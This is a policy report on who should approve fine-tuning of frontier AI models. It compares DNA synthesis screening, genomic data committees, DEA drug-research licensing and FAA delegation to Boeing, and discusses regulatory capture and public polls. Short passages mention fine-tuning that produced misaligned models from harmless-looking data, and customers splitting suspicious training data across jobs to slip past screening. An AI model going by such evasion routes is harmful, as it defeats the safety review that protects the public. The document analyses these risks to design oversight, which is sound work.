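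The government's earlier conflict with Anthropic is a possible motive for the export controls. According to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026), the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, alleging illegal retaliation. Three months later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls only on Anthropic's models. EFF, a digital rights group, called this haphazard because models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary review.

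There are also non-political explanations. Anthropic had already released its models and, according to an official, had turned down a request to pause. OpenAI showed officials its plans before launch and accepted a limited preview, so the government did not need a binding order. OpenAI, which had a contract with the Pentagon, also lost its planned open launch of GPT-5.6. Officials could have let that launch go ahead if they had simply wanted to reward a friendly company and punish an unfriendly one. The Center for American Progress reads the same events as a warning to the whole industry, which OpenAI heeded. But it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

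The evidence makes political retaliation against Anthropic plausible but doesn't establish it. Later events are evidence against it, since the company regained both models within three weeks, signed the September accord and was openly taking applications for Mythos 5.2 in November.

Two kinds of unequal treatment are better documented, and neither is partisan. One favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only large companies have read the rules. They can plan their security and launch schedules around the review, while smaller competitors have to guess. The disadvantage is probably modest for open-source developers and developers of less advanced systems, because the framework appears to exclude them. It matters more for a small company whose closed model is near the threshold, and for any organization that wants to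 become a trusted partner.

The other favours American organizations over foreign ones, and officials have openly defended it. Nationality is a crude measure of trustworthiness, as the British institute's exclusion shows. But favouring domestic users follows a declared policy about protecting American systems, so it doesn't meet the definition of politicization. It would come closer if officials made exceptions for governments they liked. Without published rules for foreign partners, allies would have trouble telling whether a decision followed policy or favouritism.

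An independent reviewer, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearance, could examine every application and decision without exposing any secrets. The reviewer could compare the approval rates of similar organizations, then publish the totals and any cases in which officials departed from their criteria. This would protect applicants against favouritism and the administration against false accusations. At present, only the officials who chose the partners can make such a check, along with developers for their own customers.

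### What carries over to fine-tuning

Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention fine-tuning, and neither do the published accounts of the framework, Gold Eagle and the September accord. The partners in the GPT-5.6 preview used the model through OpenAI's API and Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI didn't offer them a way to fine-tune it, and had stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers seven weeks earlier.

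A customized model could in principle become a covered frontier model, because the NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability regardless of how the model acquired it. A model that a security company fine-tuned to attack networks might cross the threshold, but one that a vaccine firm trained to predict toxicity would not, even if it were more dangerous, because the benchmark doesn't cover biology. The government has encouraged developers to submit models that are as close as possible to the version they will release. That is sensible for an ordinary launch, but reviewers would learn little about a version that a customer creates months later.

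The procedure would be hard to extend to every fine-tuning job. Developers release a handful of frontier models a year, whereas a host that submitted 500 jobs a month for a 30-day review would have about 500 under review at any time. Approving each customer once would be quicker, but it would not catch a trusted customer that accidentally weakened its model's safeguards.

The informal pressure would extend to fine-tuning much more easily. Very few companies host fine-tuning for advanced models, so officials could influence most of the market with a few phone calls, without a new law or a public order. A company that wanted approval for its next launch would have a strong reason to agree.

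Approving fine-tuning would also give officials more opportunity for political favouritism than approving early use does. To approve an early user, they need to know little more than who it is. A fine-tuning application shows what the customer wants the model to do and often includes the training material. A campaign group might want to train a model on its speeches, or a newspaper might want to train one on leaked government documents. An official could refuse either application because of its content and give security as the reason. The Center for American Progress already worries that the administration might secretly demand changes to models' output as a condition of release, and it cites the administration's executive order against "woke AI".

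One safeguard would be to divide information about applicants between the government and the host. The government may know things about an applicant that a host can't find out, such as links to a foreign intelligence service, and it needs only a name and an address to check for them. The host could keep the training file, test the customized model and share the file with officials only if a test found a specific danger. Officials would then have fewer chances to judge an application by its politics.

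## Speed, capture and errors in other permission systems

Public control over fine-tuning has no track record, and by the end of 2026 US officials had been approving early users of new AI models for only about six months. Permission systems in other fields have much longer records. They control who can buy synthetic DNA, obtain research volunteers' genetic data, study illegal drugs or certify that a new aircraft is safe to fly. Each resembles a different way of handling fine-tuning requests.

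| Field | Who sets the criteria | Who decides each case | Closest design for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA in the United States | First an industry group, then the federal government | The company that makes the DNA | The host applies public criteria |
| Controlled-access genomic data | Research funders and the institutions that hold the data | A data access committee | An independent committee decides |
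| US research on Schedule I drugs | Congress and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | The DEA, after a scientific review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A regulator licenses each customer |
| Airworthiness certificates for Boeing aircraft | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | FAA inspectors, or a unit inside Boeing that acts for the FAA | The host decides on a regulator's behalf |

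### DNA synthesis

A company that makes DNA to order could supply the genes of a dangerous virus if it didn't check what its customers were buying. In 2009 an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, adopted a common protocol for screening orders. The Department of Health and Human Services followed with its voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), which was meant to prevent people with ill intent from obtaining genetic material from regulated pathogens and toxins.

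The government attached a penalty only in 2024. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by the federal health agency ASPR, allows researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that follow it. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a provider declares that it complies, either on a public website or to the customer and the funding agency, and compares each order with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins. From 13 October 2026, it was also supposed to check every stretch of 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and look for short fragments that a customer could order separately and join together.

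In May 2025, however, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. ASPR had not posted a new version by September 2026, so it is doubtful that providers had to meet the stricter October requirements. The framework also has a large gap in that a company that pays for its own research can still buy from a provider that doesn't screen. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to give agencies clearer authority over synthesis, including benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

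The delay here was in setting the criteria. Providers can screen an order without waiting for an official, but the government took 14 years to move from guidance to a funding condition, then reopened the rules a year later. If fine-tuning criteria changed at that pace, hosts would apply rules written for models no longer in use.

There seem to be no official figures on how long screening delays an order, how many orders providers refuse or how often a dangerous one gets through. A declaration of compliance doesn't show any of this. A regulator that left fine-tuning decisions to hosts could avoid the same gap by requiring hosts to publish waiting times and refusals from the start.

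The history also shows how an industry can benefit from writing the first draft of its own regulation. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, recommends making compulsory what responsible companies already do, and argues that this would give those companies a competitive advantage. That may be a good way to spread a sound practice, but it also gives established providers a reason to favour rules that they already meet and newcomers don't. This creates an opportunity for capture, although there is no evidence here that providers weakened the screening rules to suit themselves.

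The comparison with fine-tuning fails mainly because a DNA provider can check an order against a list of known dangers, while no such list exists for training files. Fine-tuning experiments have produced misaligned models from data that looked harmless. The problem of split orders does carry over, because a customer could divide suspicious training data among several jobs, and a host that examined each file separately might miss the pattern.

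### Genomic data

Researchers often share volunteers' genetic and health data under controlled access, because publishing it could expose private information. Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015), in *From the principles of genomic data sharing to the practices*, describe the data access committees that approve or refuse requests. These committees are usually independent, so the scientists who collected the data don't decide which colleagues and rivals may use it. A developer that receives a fine-tuning request from a competitor has a similar conflict of interest.

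Waiting times range from weeks to months. The 2014 survey *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* included 80 researchers who had used dbGaP, the main US database of this kind. Of these, 37.5% needed less than three months to complete their first application and receive the data, and another 37.5% needed three to four months. Recent papers give shorter times. According to *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* (2026), the responsible US committee typically answers within several weeks. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture* (2025) gives three to nine weeks for data from three large US health studies. These recent figures come from short notes on data availability and may leave out the time spent preparing an application, so they don't prove that the process has become faster.

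The best measurement comes from Britain. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* describes a service through which researchers apply for data from 42 long-running health studies, not all of it genetic. The target for a committee decision is 28 days. The median is also 28 days, but the mean is 40, so some applicants must have waited far longer. Under a similar system, a company planning a product around a customized model would have to allow for a long wait, because it couldn't know in advance how long its decision would take.

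Part of the delay comes from how committees work. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of committee members, found that 37% of committees require every member to help process a request, and 41% require unanimity to approve one. About 17% receive more than 100 requests a month. Yet 71% of members said their job description didn't mention this work, which suggests many do it on top of their ordinary duties. A fine-tuning committee that relied on experts with other jobs would probably slow down as soon as demand grew.

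Applicants for the same data can also face different review requirements. Among the dbGaP users in the 2014 survey, 16% went through a full ethics review and 38% a quicker one, while 20% had the requirement waived and 15% worked at institutions that didn't require approval. Some of this variation may reflect differences between projects, but a common rule would have made it easier to tell how much.

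Shared paperwork has helped speed up access. Of the 42 studies on the British platform, 38 accept its standard legal agreement and 28 accept a streamlined application. When the data are already on the platform, a researcher typically gets access within 24 hours of completing the agreement. Fine-tuning hosts could save time in the same way, though the committee would still need as long as before to judge each application.

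Comparable figures on refusals are hard to find, so these records are better evidence of speed than of accuracy. The comparison is also limited because a committee can work out what an existing data set would reveal before releasing it, while someone who approves a fine-tuning job has to judge a model that nobody has trained yet.

### Research on Schedule I drugs

Schedule I is the most restricted category in US drug law, for substances with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. It includes heroin, LSD and psilocybin, the active compound in some psychedelic mushrooms. Scientists may study these drugs, but only with the government's permission. GAO's *Drug Control*, a report by the auditors who work for Congress, describes the process:

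1. The researcher gets approval from their institution and, where necessary, their state.
2. The DEA checks that the application is complete.
3. The FDA assesses the researcher's qualifications and the scientific merit of the project. Meanwhile, the DEA inspects the site and checks the backgrounds of the people who will handle the drug.
4. The DEA makes the final decision.

A trial on human volunteers also needs a separate application to the FDA. The DEA approved only 134 new registrations for Schedule I research in fiscal year 2022, down from 189 in 2019. A single fine-tuning host could receive more than 134 applications in a week.

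Refusals appear to be rare. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* found that the DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances since 2018. The sample is too small to rule out an occasional refusal. If the DEA refused one applicant in ten on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of approving all 28 (0.9²⁸). The approval rate also leaves out anyone who gave up or never applied. It could mean that the process deters unsuitable applicants, or that it delays suitable ones by months without changing the outcome.

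The waiting time depends heavily on which steps one counts. The FDA allows itself 21 days to review a project that doesn't involve human volunteers. *Psychedelics and the Serotonin Hypothesis of Eating Disorders* (2025) puts the DEA's whole process at several months. Barnett, Vest and colleagues (2024), in *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs*, say that a trial can take one to two years or longer to get from a finished plan to the first dose. They include former employees of the DEA and the FDA, but their figure is an estimate from experience, not a measurement.

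DEA officials told GAO that the longest delay usually comes from waiting for applicants to send documents they should already have. That may be true of the DEA's part of the process, but researchers also wait because several authorities must act in sequence. Barkholtz and Naviaux (2026), in *Bridging the Regulatory Chasm in Investigator‐Initiated Human Subject Cannabis Research*, complain that the FDA reviews a trial before it can start and then takes part in a further review for the DEA. Barnett and colleagues found a worse problem in Massachusetts, where the state form asked for a DEA licence number but the DEA wanted the state licence first.

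Barnett and colleagues also report that DEA investigators differ considerably in how they interpret the requirements for storing and tracking drugs. Under the DEA's manual, researchers who change a study without altering the dose should wait for approval, but the agency usually doesn't reply. This would be a serious problem in fine-tuning, where customers routinely correct their training data and train again. A regulator would have to state clearly which changes need a new decision and respond when customers request one.

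The DEA can approve research on a named compound that stays the same throughout a study, and an inspector can count the doses in a safe. A regulator of fine-tuning has nothing similar to count, and a customer's tenth training run may produce a model with different abilities from the first.

### Boeing's power to certify its own aircraft

Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme, approved companies, including aircraft makers, carry out certain checks and issue certificates on the agency's behalf. The FAA (2026) explains that Boeing's unit is a separate group within the company whose staff represent the agency. One task is issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm at the end of production that a particular aircraft is safe to operate. Companies also do part of the separate work of approving designs for new types of aircraft.

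Delegation is attractive for fine-tuning because the host already holds most of the evidence, but the agency still needs enough staff and information to check its delegates. According to *Audit Reports*, auditors found as early as 2015 that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many people it needed to oversee its delegates. Its staffing model left out important details, such as the complexity of each company's projects. Inspectors and engineers also lacked adequate guidance and tools for focusing on the biggest risks.

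Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for that model, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production quality problems. Congress also restricted how the FAA delegates design work. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA may not delegate certain tasks on safety-critical features to Boeing until the agency has checked Boeing's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

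These reforms didn't end the FAA's dependence on Boeing for information. An audit of 737 and 787 production by the Transportation Department's watchdog (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024) examined complaints of undue pressure, meaning interference with staff who work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA had told Boeing to report such complaints but didn't require enough detail, and changes to its own review process slowed its response.

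In August 2023, FAA officials began a request to return some certification authority to Boeing. They didn't know that investigations into undue pressure were still under way, and the agency had no criteria for when Boeing should get its authority back. Five months later, an improperly installed panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Flying's *DOT Audit* reported that the DOT's watchdog had concluded the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production lines was "not effective".

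The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) obtained a May 2024 survey of Boeing staff in which only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards. A separate expert panel made 53 recommendations on delegated certification, 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both (FAA, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

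It is less clear whether this amounts to regulatory capture. The record shows that the FAA lacked information and had trouble checking Boeing, the firm it depended on. It doesn't show that FAA officials put Boeing's interests ahead of safety, and they withheld from Boeing the right to certify the 737 MAX for more than six years. The difference may not matter much to passengers, since a regulator that can't see a problem protects them no better than one that ignores it, but the remedies differ. Limits on officials taking industry jobs might reduce capture, but they wouldn't help the FAA learn what was happening on a factory floor.

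The FAA's method for returning authority to Boeing is worth copying. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months of comparable findings on production quality, the FAA restored Boeing's authority over all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in July 2026. A regulator could alternate with a fine-tuning host in deciding fine-tuning requests, then compare how the models each approved behaved. This would help show whether companies or public bodies judge the requests better.

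The test has weaknesses. Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, which gave it a reason to be careful. Eight months is also a short time to find rare defects, and the FAA's announcement doesn't say how many problems either side found. A host could likewise behave well during a trial and relax afterwards, so the regulator would need to keep making unannounced checks.

If a regulator delegated fine-tuning decisions, the host's reviewers should be able to report pressure to the regulator without going through their managers. The regulator should also publish in advance the conditions for withdrawing and restoring the host's authority. The FAA had agreed to set such criteria for Boeing by the end of September 2025, six years after it first withdrew Boeing's authority.

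Every new 737 MAX is supposed to match an approved design, so an inspector can look for departures from it. Because fine-tuning is meant to change a model, an inspector has no finished design to compare the result with and has to decide which changes are dangerous.

### What a delay would cost an AI customer

A few weeks' wait does limited harm to a health study that runs for ten years. It could matter much more in AI, where the leading models change several times a year. As an illustration, suppose a developer releases a better model every 120 days, and a customer can start fine-tuning the current one only after an approval. The customer loses

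share of leading life lost = waiting time ÷ 120 days

so a 60-day approval uses up half the time for which the model is the best available. The table also shows what happens if the customer needs three approvals in a row because it changes its training data twice.

| Wait for each approval | Lost with one approval | Lost with three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 35% |
| 28 days, the British platform's median | 23% | 70% |
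| 60 days | 50% | All of it |

The 120 days are an assumption, but not an extreme one. Anthropic released new versions of its leading model in June, September and November 2026. Officials took 12 days to clear OpenAI's wider launch of GPT-5.6, a tenth of the assumed 120.

The calculation overstates the loss for many customers. A model still works after a newer one comes out, and a hospital that wants to sort billing codes may not need the best model. Most of the models that customers can fine-tune today are already behind the frontier. Customers can also prepare their data and safety tests while they wait, and may be able to reuse both with the next model. The loss is greatest for customers in a race, such as a security company that needs to find flaws before attackers do.

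Three approvals in a row do more harm than one slow approval, and fine-tuning differs most from the older fields in this respect. A regulator could reduce the harm by approving a range of changes at the start. The customer could then correct errors and add similar examples without asking again, but would need a new decision to add a hazardous subject or much more training.

### Pre-approved organizations

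One way to save time is to check an organization once and let it start later projects with little or no further review. Congress took this approach to drug research in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), which lets a scientist already registered for research on Schedule I or II drugs begin a new Schedule I project 30 days after sending a notice. The notice names the substance and the quantity, and shows that the project qualifies. Colleagues at the same institution can work under that scientist's registration, but the DEA can hold their violations against the registered scientist.

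The quick route is open only to projects that have an FDA investigational drug application or are run or funded by one of three federal departments. A privately funded laboratory study would normally use the slower process. If fine-tuning rules gave a similar advantage to organizations with government contracts, a good start-up could wait longer than a careless contractor.

For fine-tuning, a hospital could prove its identity and security once, then notify the host of each new project. But the hospital might no longer qualify if it later lost its security staff or changed owners. The host would still have to test each customized model, though it could usually do that much faster than a regulator could repeat a background check.

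### Deadlines that agencies miss

The 2025 Act also helps researchers who aren't yet registered. Within 45 days of a complete notice, the government must either register the applicant or begin formal proceedings to refuse. This is sensible because an agency that wants to refuse has to give its reasons.

Congress gave the government six months to write the detailed regulations. Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* (2026) reported in July that the regulations were still missing six months after the deadline. Some of the group's members had tried to use the quicker route and got no help. The group campaigns for looser drug laws, but Representative Steve Cohen has also written to the government about the missed deadline.

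An older case involves drug manufacturers, who can ask the DEA to raise their production limits during a shortage. The law gave the agency 30 days to reply. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported GAO's finding that the DEA met this deadline for only 21% of requests and took nearly 60 days on average, which the DEA blamed on a lack of staff. A deadline for fine-tuning decisions would therefore do little unless the agency making them had enough reviewers or missing the deadline had an automatic consequence.

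Having no deadline can be worse. The DEA has no set timetable for deciding requests to use psilocybin in religious ceremonies, and GAO found that applicants had been waiting from eight months to over three years. Those cases raise difficult questions about religious freedom, so they are a poor guide to ordinary applications, but they show how long an awkward request can wait when officials face no consequence for leaving it undecided.

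### Approval by default

If an authority doesn't answer in time, the rules can treat its silence as a yes or a no. The British data platform treats a request as closed if the committee hasn't responded within 200 days. The FDA does the opposite with clinical trials, which can generally begin 30 days after the application unless the agency has stopped them. According to Barnett and colleagues, FDA reviewers sometimes send their concerns so late that the researchers have only 24 to 48 hours to respond. But the applicant does get an answer, and the agency can still block a dangerous trial.

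The FDA's rule works because its reviewers can usually act within the 30 days. The outcome would be very different at an agency as late as the DEA was with shortage requests. Suppose a fine-tuning regulator reviewed 21% of applications on time and approved the rest automatically. If its reviews caught 60% of malicious applications, about as many as the best-equipped auditor in Egler and colleagues' experiment, it would stop only

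0.21 × 0.60 ≈ 13%

of them. Automatic refusal would stop far more attackers, but also about 80% of legitimate customers, even if the reviews themselves wrongly refused only 5%. Neither default can make up for a shortage of reviewers.

Automatic approval can also become routine without anyone deciding how much risk it adds. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration’s Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) examined how doctors and other practitioners get permission to handle controlled drugs. Between fiscal years 2022 and 2024, the DEA's computer system approved about 1.5 million renewals without staff review, roughly 70% of all applications the agency received. Officials couldn't find any record that the risks had been assessed before the system went into use.

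The auditors checked 300 practitioners and found three with expired state licences. Another eight had arrests and periods of probation on their state records, but DEA staff had referred only two for further investigation. The auditors chose the sample by judgement, not at random, so it can't show how common such cases are. Human reviewers may have made some of the errors. An earlier GAO check found 864 potentially ineligible or high-risk registrants among 1.4 million, which suggests that clear mistakes are rare. Problems the DEA had no means of noticing are more worrying, since it had fewer than 700 investigators for over 1.9 million practitioners and did not routinely inspect them.

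Applicants' fees pay for the whole programme and brought in more than $1.8 billion between 2022 and 2024, but 19% of the specialist posts were vacant in July 2025, after a hiring freeze. To handle the applications the computer didn't approve, each of the 81 specialists in post would have had to process about 11 per working day. Charging fine-tuning customers for their reviews would therefore not guarantee quick or careful decisions unless the regulator could spend the money on staff.

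Default approval is most defensible for fine-tuning jobs that could do little damage, such as teaching a small model a company's house style. For jobs involving toxic chemicals or hacking, it is safer to make the applicant wait for a decision. Someone would have to sort the applications by risk first, and an attacker would try to get a dangerous job classed as low-risk, so the regulator should examine a random sample of the automatic approvals.

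Hosted models also allow a compromise that doesn't work for a drug or a flask of virus. A host could train the model and give the customer limited use of it during the review, then switch it off if the reviewers found a problem. The customer would lose less time, and the reviewers could test the actual model instead of guessing from the training file. But the model might give someone dangerous information before the review ended, and switching it off would not undo that.

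## What interviews and surveys show about capture and trust

The FAA's dealings with Boeing left it unclear whether officials had favoured the company or couldn't see what it was doing. Critics of public control over AI often call both problems regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture more strictly, as a policy that harms the public interest because industry influenced the people who made it. This definition excludes bad rules that officials wrote without industry's influence and good rules that a company suggested.

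### How companies could shape the rules on fine-tuning

A company can set the agenda before anyone drafts a rule by publishing its own procedure. Officials with nothing else to work from treat it as the starting point, and the debate is then about how to adjust it. If a regulator began with OpenAI's list of harm categories for customized models, which has no separate categories for biological weapons or hacking, people might argue for months about the pass marks and never discuss what the list leaves out. In a standards body staffed by developers, the companies' engineers would probably write the first draft.

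Companies can also influence well-meaning officials by controlling the information those officials receive. A host, which holds most of the evidence, might report how many dangerous jobs it blocked but not how many legitimate ones it refused, so strict checks would seem to do little harm to legitimate users. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more and can produce more statistics than their opponents. In a standards body, a patients' group might have a vote but no data to challenge the companies' figures.

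Few people know how to test customized models, so a regulator would hire many of them from the hosts, and some would later return. An official who hopes for a job at a host has a reason to avoid strict decisions. One interviewee expected the people who write the first AI rules to be especially attractive to companies. Company delegates to a standards body have a similar incentive without changing jobs, because their employers pay them while they serve.

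Compliance costs can favour large firms even if nobody intends it. For a host,

cost per fine-tuning job = F ÷ n + v

where F is the yearly fixed cost of meeting the rules, n is the number of jobs and v is the cost of checking each one. If F is $2 million and v is $100, a host with 50,000 jobs a year pays $140 per job, while one with 500 pays $4,100. In a standards body, a large host could help to set F itself.

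*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, regulators know less than companies, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Fine-tuning of hosted frontier models meets all three conditions.

### What policy experts told interviewers

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, mostly in the United States. Wei's team showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Although the study's title mentions fine-tuning, the study is about regulating general-purpose AI, not about permission to fine-tune models. The table lists the forms of influence that came up most often.

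| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials and meet them privately | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote research that suits them | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical expertise or social standing | 7 |
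| Media capture | Influence journalists and their outlets | 7 |

These figures show what informed observers worry about, not how often each channel changes a policy. The list may have prompted some answers, and the researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

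Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model costs a billion dollars. That reasoning doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which small hosts can offer for open-weight models and small customers can afford. A fine-tuning regulator should therefore expect pressure both for weak tests of what hosts sell and for expensive checks that smaller rivals can't afford.

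Some interviewees didn't yet consider the movement of staff between government and AI companies a major problem, while others expected it to grow once agencies had rules to enforce. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company.

Wei and colleagues propose several protections, drawing on the interviews and earlier research:

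- Government and civil society should have their own technical experts, and auditors and researchers should have funding that doesn't come from industry.
- People outside the industry should take part before officials draft a rule, because the first framing is hard to change.
- Companies should have to report information that officials can verify.
- Ethics offices should enforce limits on jobs after government service, and regulators should pay well enough to keep their staff.
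- Watchdogs, public advocates or independent reviewers should examine the rules.

Most interviewees doubted that transparency alone would be enough, and many thought targeted measures could do little to stop officials deferring to people they admire. Wider participation can slow rule-making. For fine-tuning, requiring hosts to publish their refusals and waiting times would weaken their control of information.

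Later research adds more examples of influence than proof of captured policies. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles from 2023 to 2025. The articles covered the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases. The most common types were claims that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or disputed interpretations of laws in areas such as competition, privacy and copyright. However, articles about political disputes are likely to contain a lot of lobbying, and a company's complaint about regulation doesn't necessarily mean that it changed a law.

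*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, points out that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. The paper's greater concern is that other groups, such as lawyers, health-care companies and universities, might sway a regulator. For example, lawyers who felt threatened by customized models could press for criteria that made fine-tuning for legal work almost impossible, even if rules kept AI companies off the regulator's board.

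### Whether company discretion avoids capture

A developer that decides for itself who may fine-tune its models already has the power that capture would give it, yet critics who warn of capture often conclude that developers should keep the decision. One interviewee listed limiting regulation to industry self-regulation among the outcomes of capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that warn about capture when the warning serves their own interests. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives that name to the use of such warnings to oppose regulation.

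The critics could still be right that a captured regulator would be worse than no regulator. It could impose one developer's bad criteria on every host, which would leave a rejected hospital with nowhere else to apply. Official approval may also lead the public to trust tests that are too weak.

Suppose G is the value of public control that works well, D the value of developer discretion and C the value of captured public control, with G the highest and C the lowest. Public control is then better on average if

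probability of capture < (G − D) ÷ (G − C)

If decisions by a good regulator are worth 10, those by developers 4 and those by a captured regulator 1, public control is the better choice unless the probability of capture exceeds 67%. If developers decide nearly as well as a good regulator, with a value of 9, that threshold falls to 11%. If a captured regulator would decide no worse than developers, public control is better at any probability of capture below 100%.

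The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the risk of capture can't settle the question unless we also judge how well developers decide now. Capture by companies would also do less damage if the rules were a public minimum standard that expired unless legislators renewed it and that any competent new host could afford to meet.

Power can also become concentrated without capture by industry. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases and export controls could both leave control of advanced AI with a few companies and US agencies. It is about the use of models, but a system for approving fine-tuning would have the same weakness if a few hosts and officials decided privately who may do it.

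### What AI experts thought about checking customers

An early survey found wide support among experts for screening customers. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 statements about what leading developers should do, and 51 replied. Of the 38 who responded to the statement that developers should conduct know-your-customer screening "before giving people the ability to use powerful models", 33 agreed and none disagreed. Outside audits of models before release had even broader support, with 50 of 51 in favour.

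One survey statement was that developers should treat significant updates to a released model, such as additional fine-tuning, much like a new model and repeat the risk assessment. Of 51 respondents, 41 agreed and seven disagreed, one of the highest levels of disagreement in the survey. The statement was about a developer's own updates, so the result only indirectly supports testing models that customers fine-tune.

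The survey covered what developers should do, not who should make them do it or who should choose their customers. On the statement closest to these questions, 37 of 51 experts agreed that developers should notify an appropriate government body before releasing a powerful model. Agreement seemed weaker among company employees than among academics, though the difference was not statistically significant. The experts answered in spring 2023, before any government had tried to approve a frontier model's users.

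Schuett and colleagues hoped their survey results would help turn company practices into standards and eventually into law. This is an efficient way to spread good ideas, but it also gives companies a way to set the agenda, and about half the respondents worked for AI developers. A standards body that used such a survey should also ask customers and people a misused model could harm.

### Polls on who should control powerful AI

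Polls of the general public address control more directly, though none of the questions discussed here is about fine-tuning. The US think tank AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) and the polling company Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) both report surveys from June. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a survey from early 2026, and Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* gives its dates and sample. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) covers the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked whom people would trust to run advanced AI.

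| Survey | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Whether the federal government or AI companies should set safety standards and judge compliance | Government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
| Verasight, June 2026, 1,690 US adults | Who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
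| Fathom, January–February 2026, 2,036 people | Whom they trust on guardrails for AI | Independent experts 71%, technology companies 61%, federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% |
| ITIF, 25 February 2026, 1,976 US adults | Whether companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or must give the military full access | May restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025, 2,000 US adults | "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" (increasingly capable AI systems) | "None of the above" came first, followed by multinational and public-private partnerships |

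The question from Sargent and colleagues comes closest to addressing access, because whoever operates a model could presumably decide who else may use or change it. But respondents saw only a short list of institutions, with no explanation of how any would choose customers.

AIPI's respondents preferred the government to companies, while Fathom's trusted companies more than federal agencies, most likely because the two surveys asked different questions. People can trust a company's engineers more than officials and still want officials to set the standards, just as patients may trust their surgeon more than the health ministry but want surgeons to need a licence. Earlier questions in AIPI's survey about reviewing models for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons may also have raised support for government.

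Fathom's figures also need caution. According to Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025), Fathom has worked on proposals for independent verification organizations, so it has an interest in showing that people trust independent experts. It says it takes no corporate donations. In its previous survey, from August and September 2025, 56% of people trusted independent experts to "ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails" and 50% trusted technology companies, according to Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025). Axios gives 42% for federal agencies. All three figures were at least nine points higher five months later, which may reflect a change in the questions more than a sudden rise in trust.

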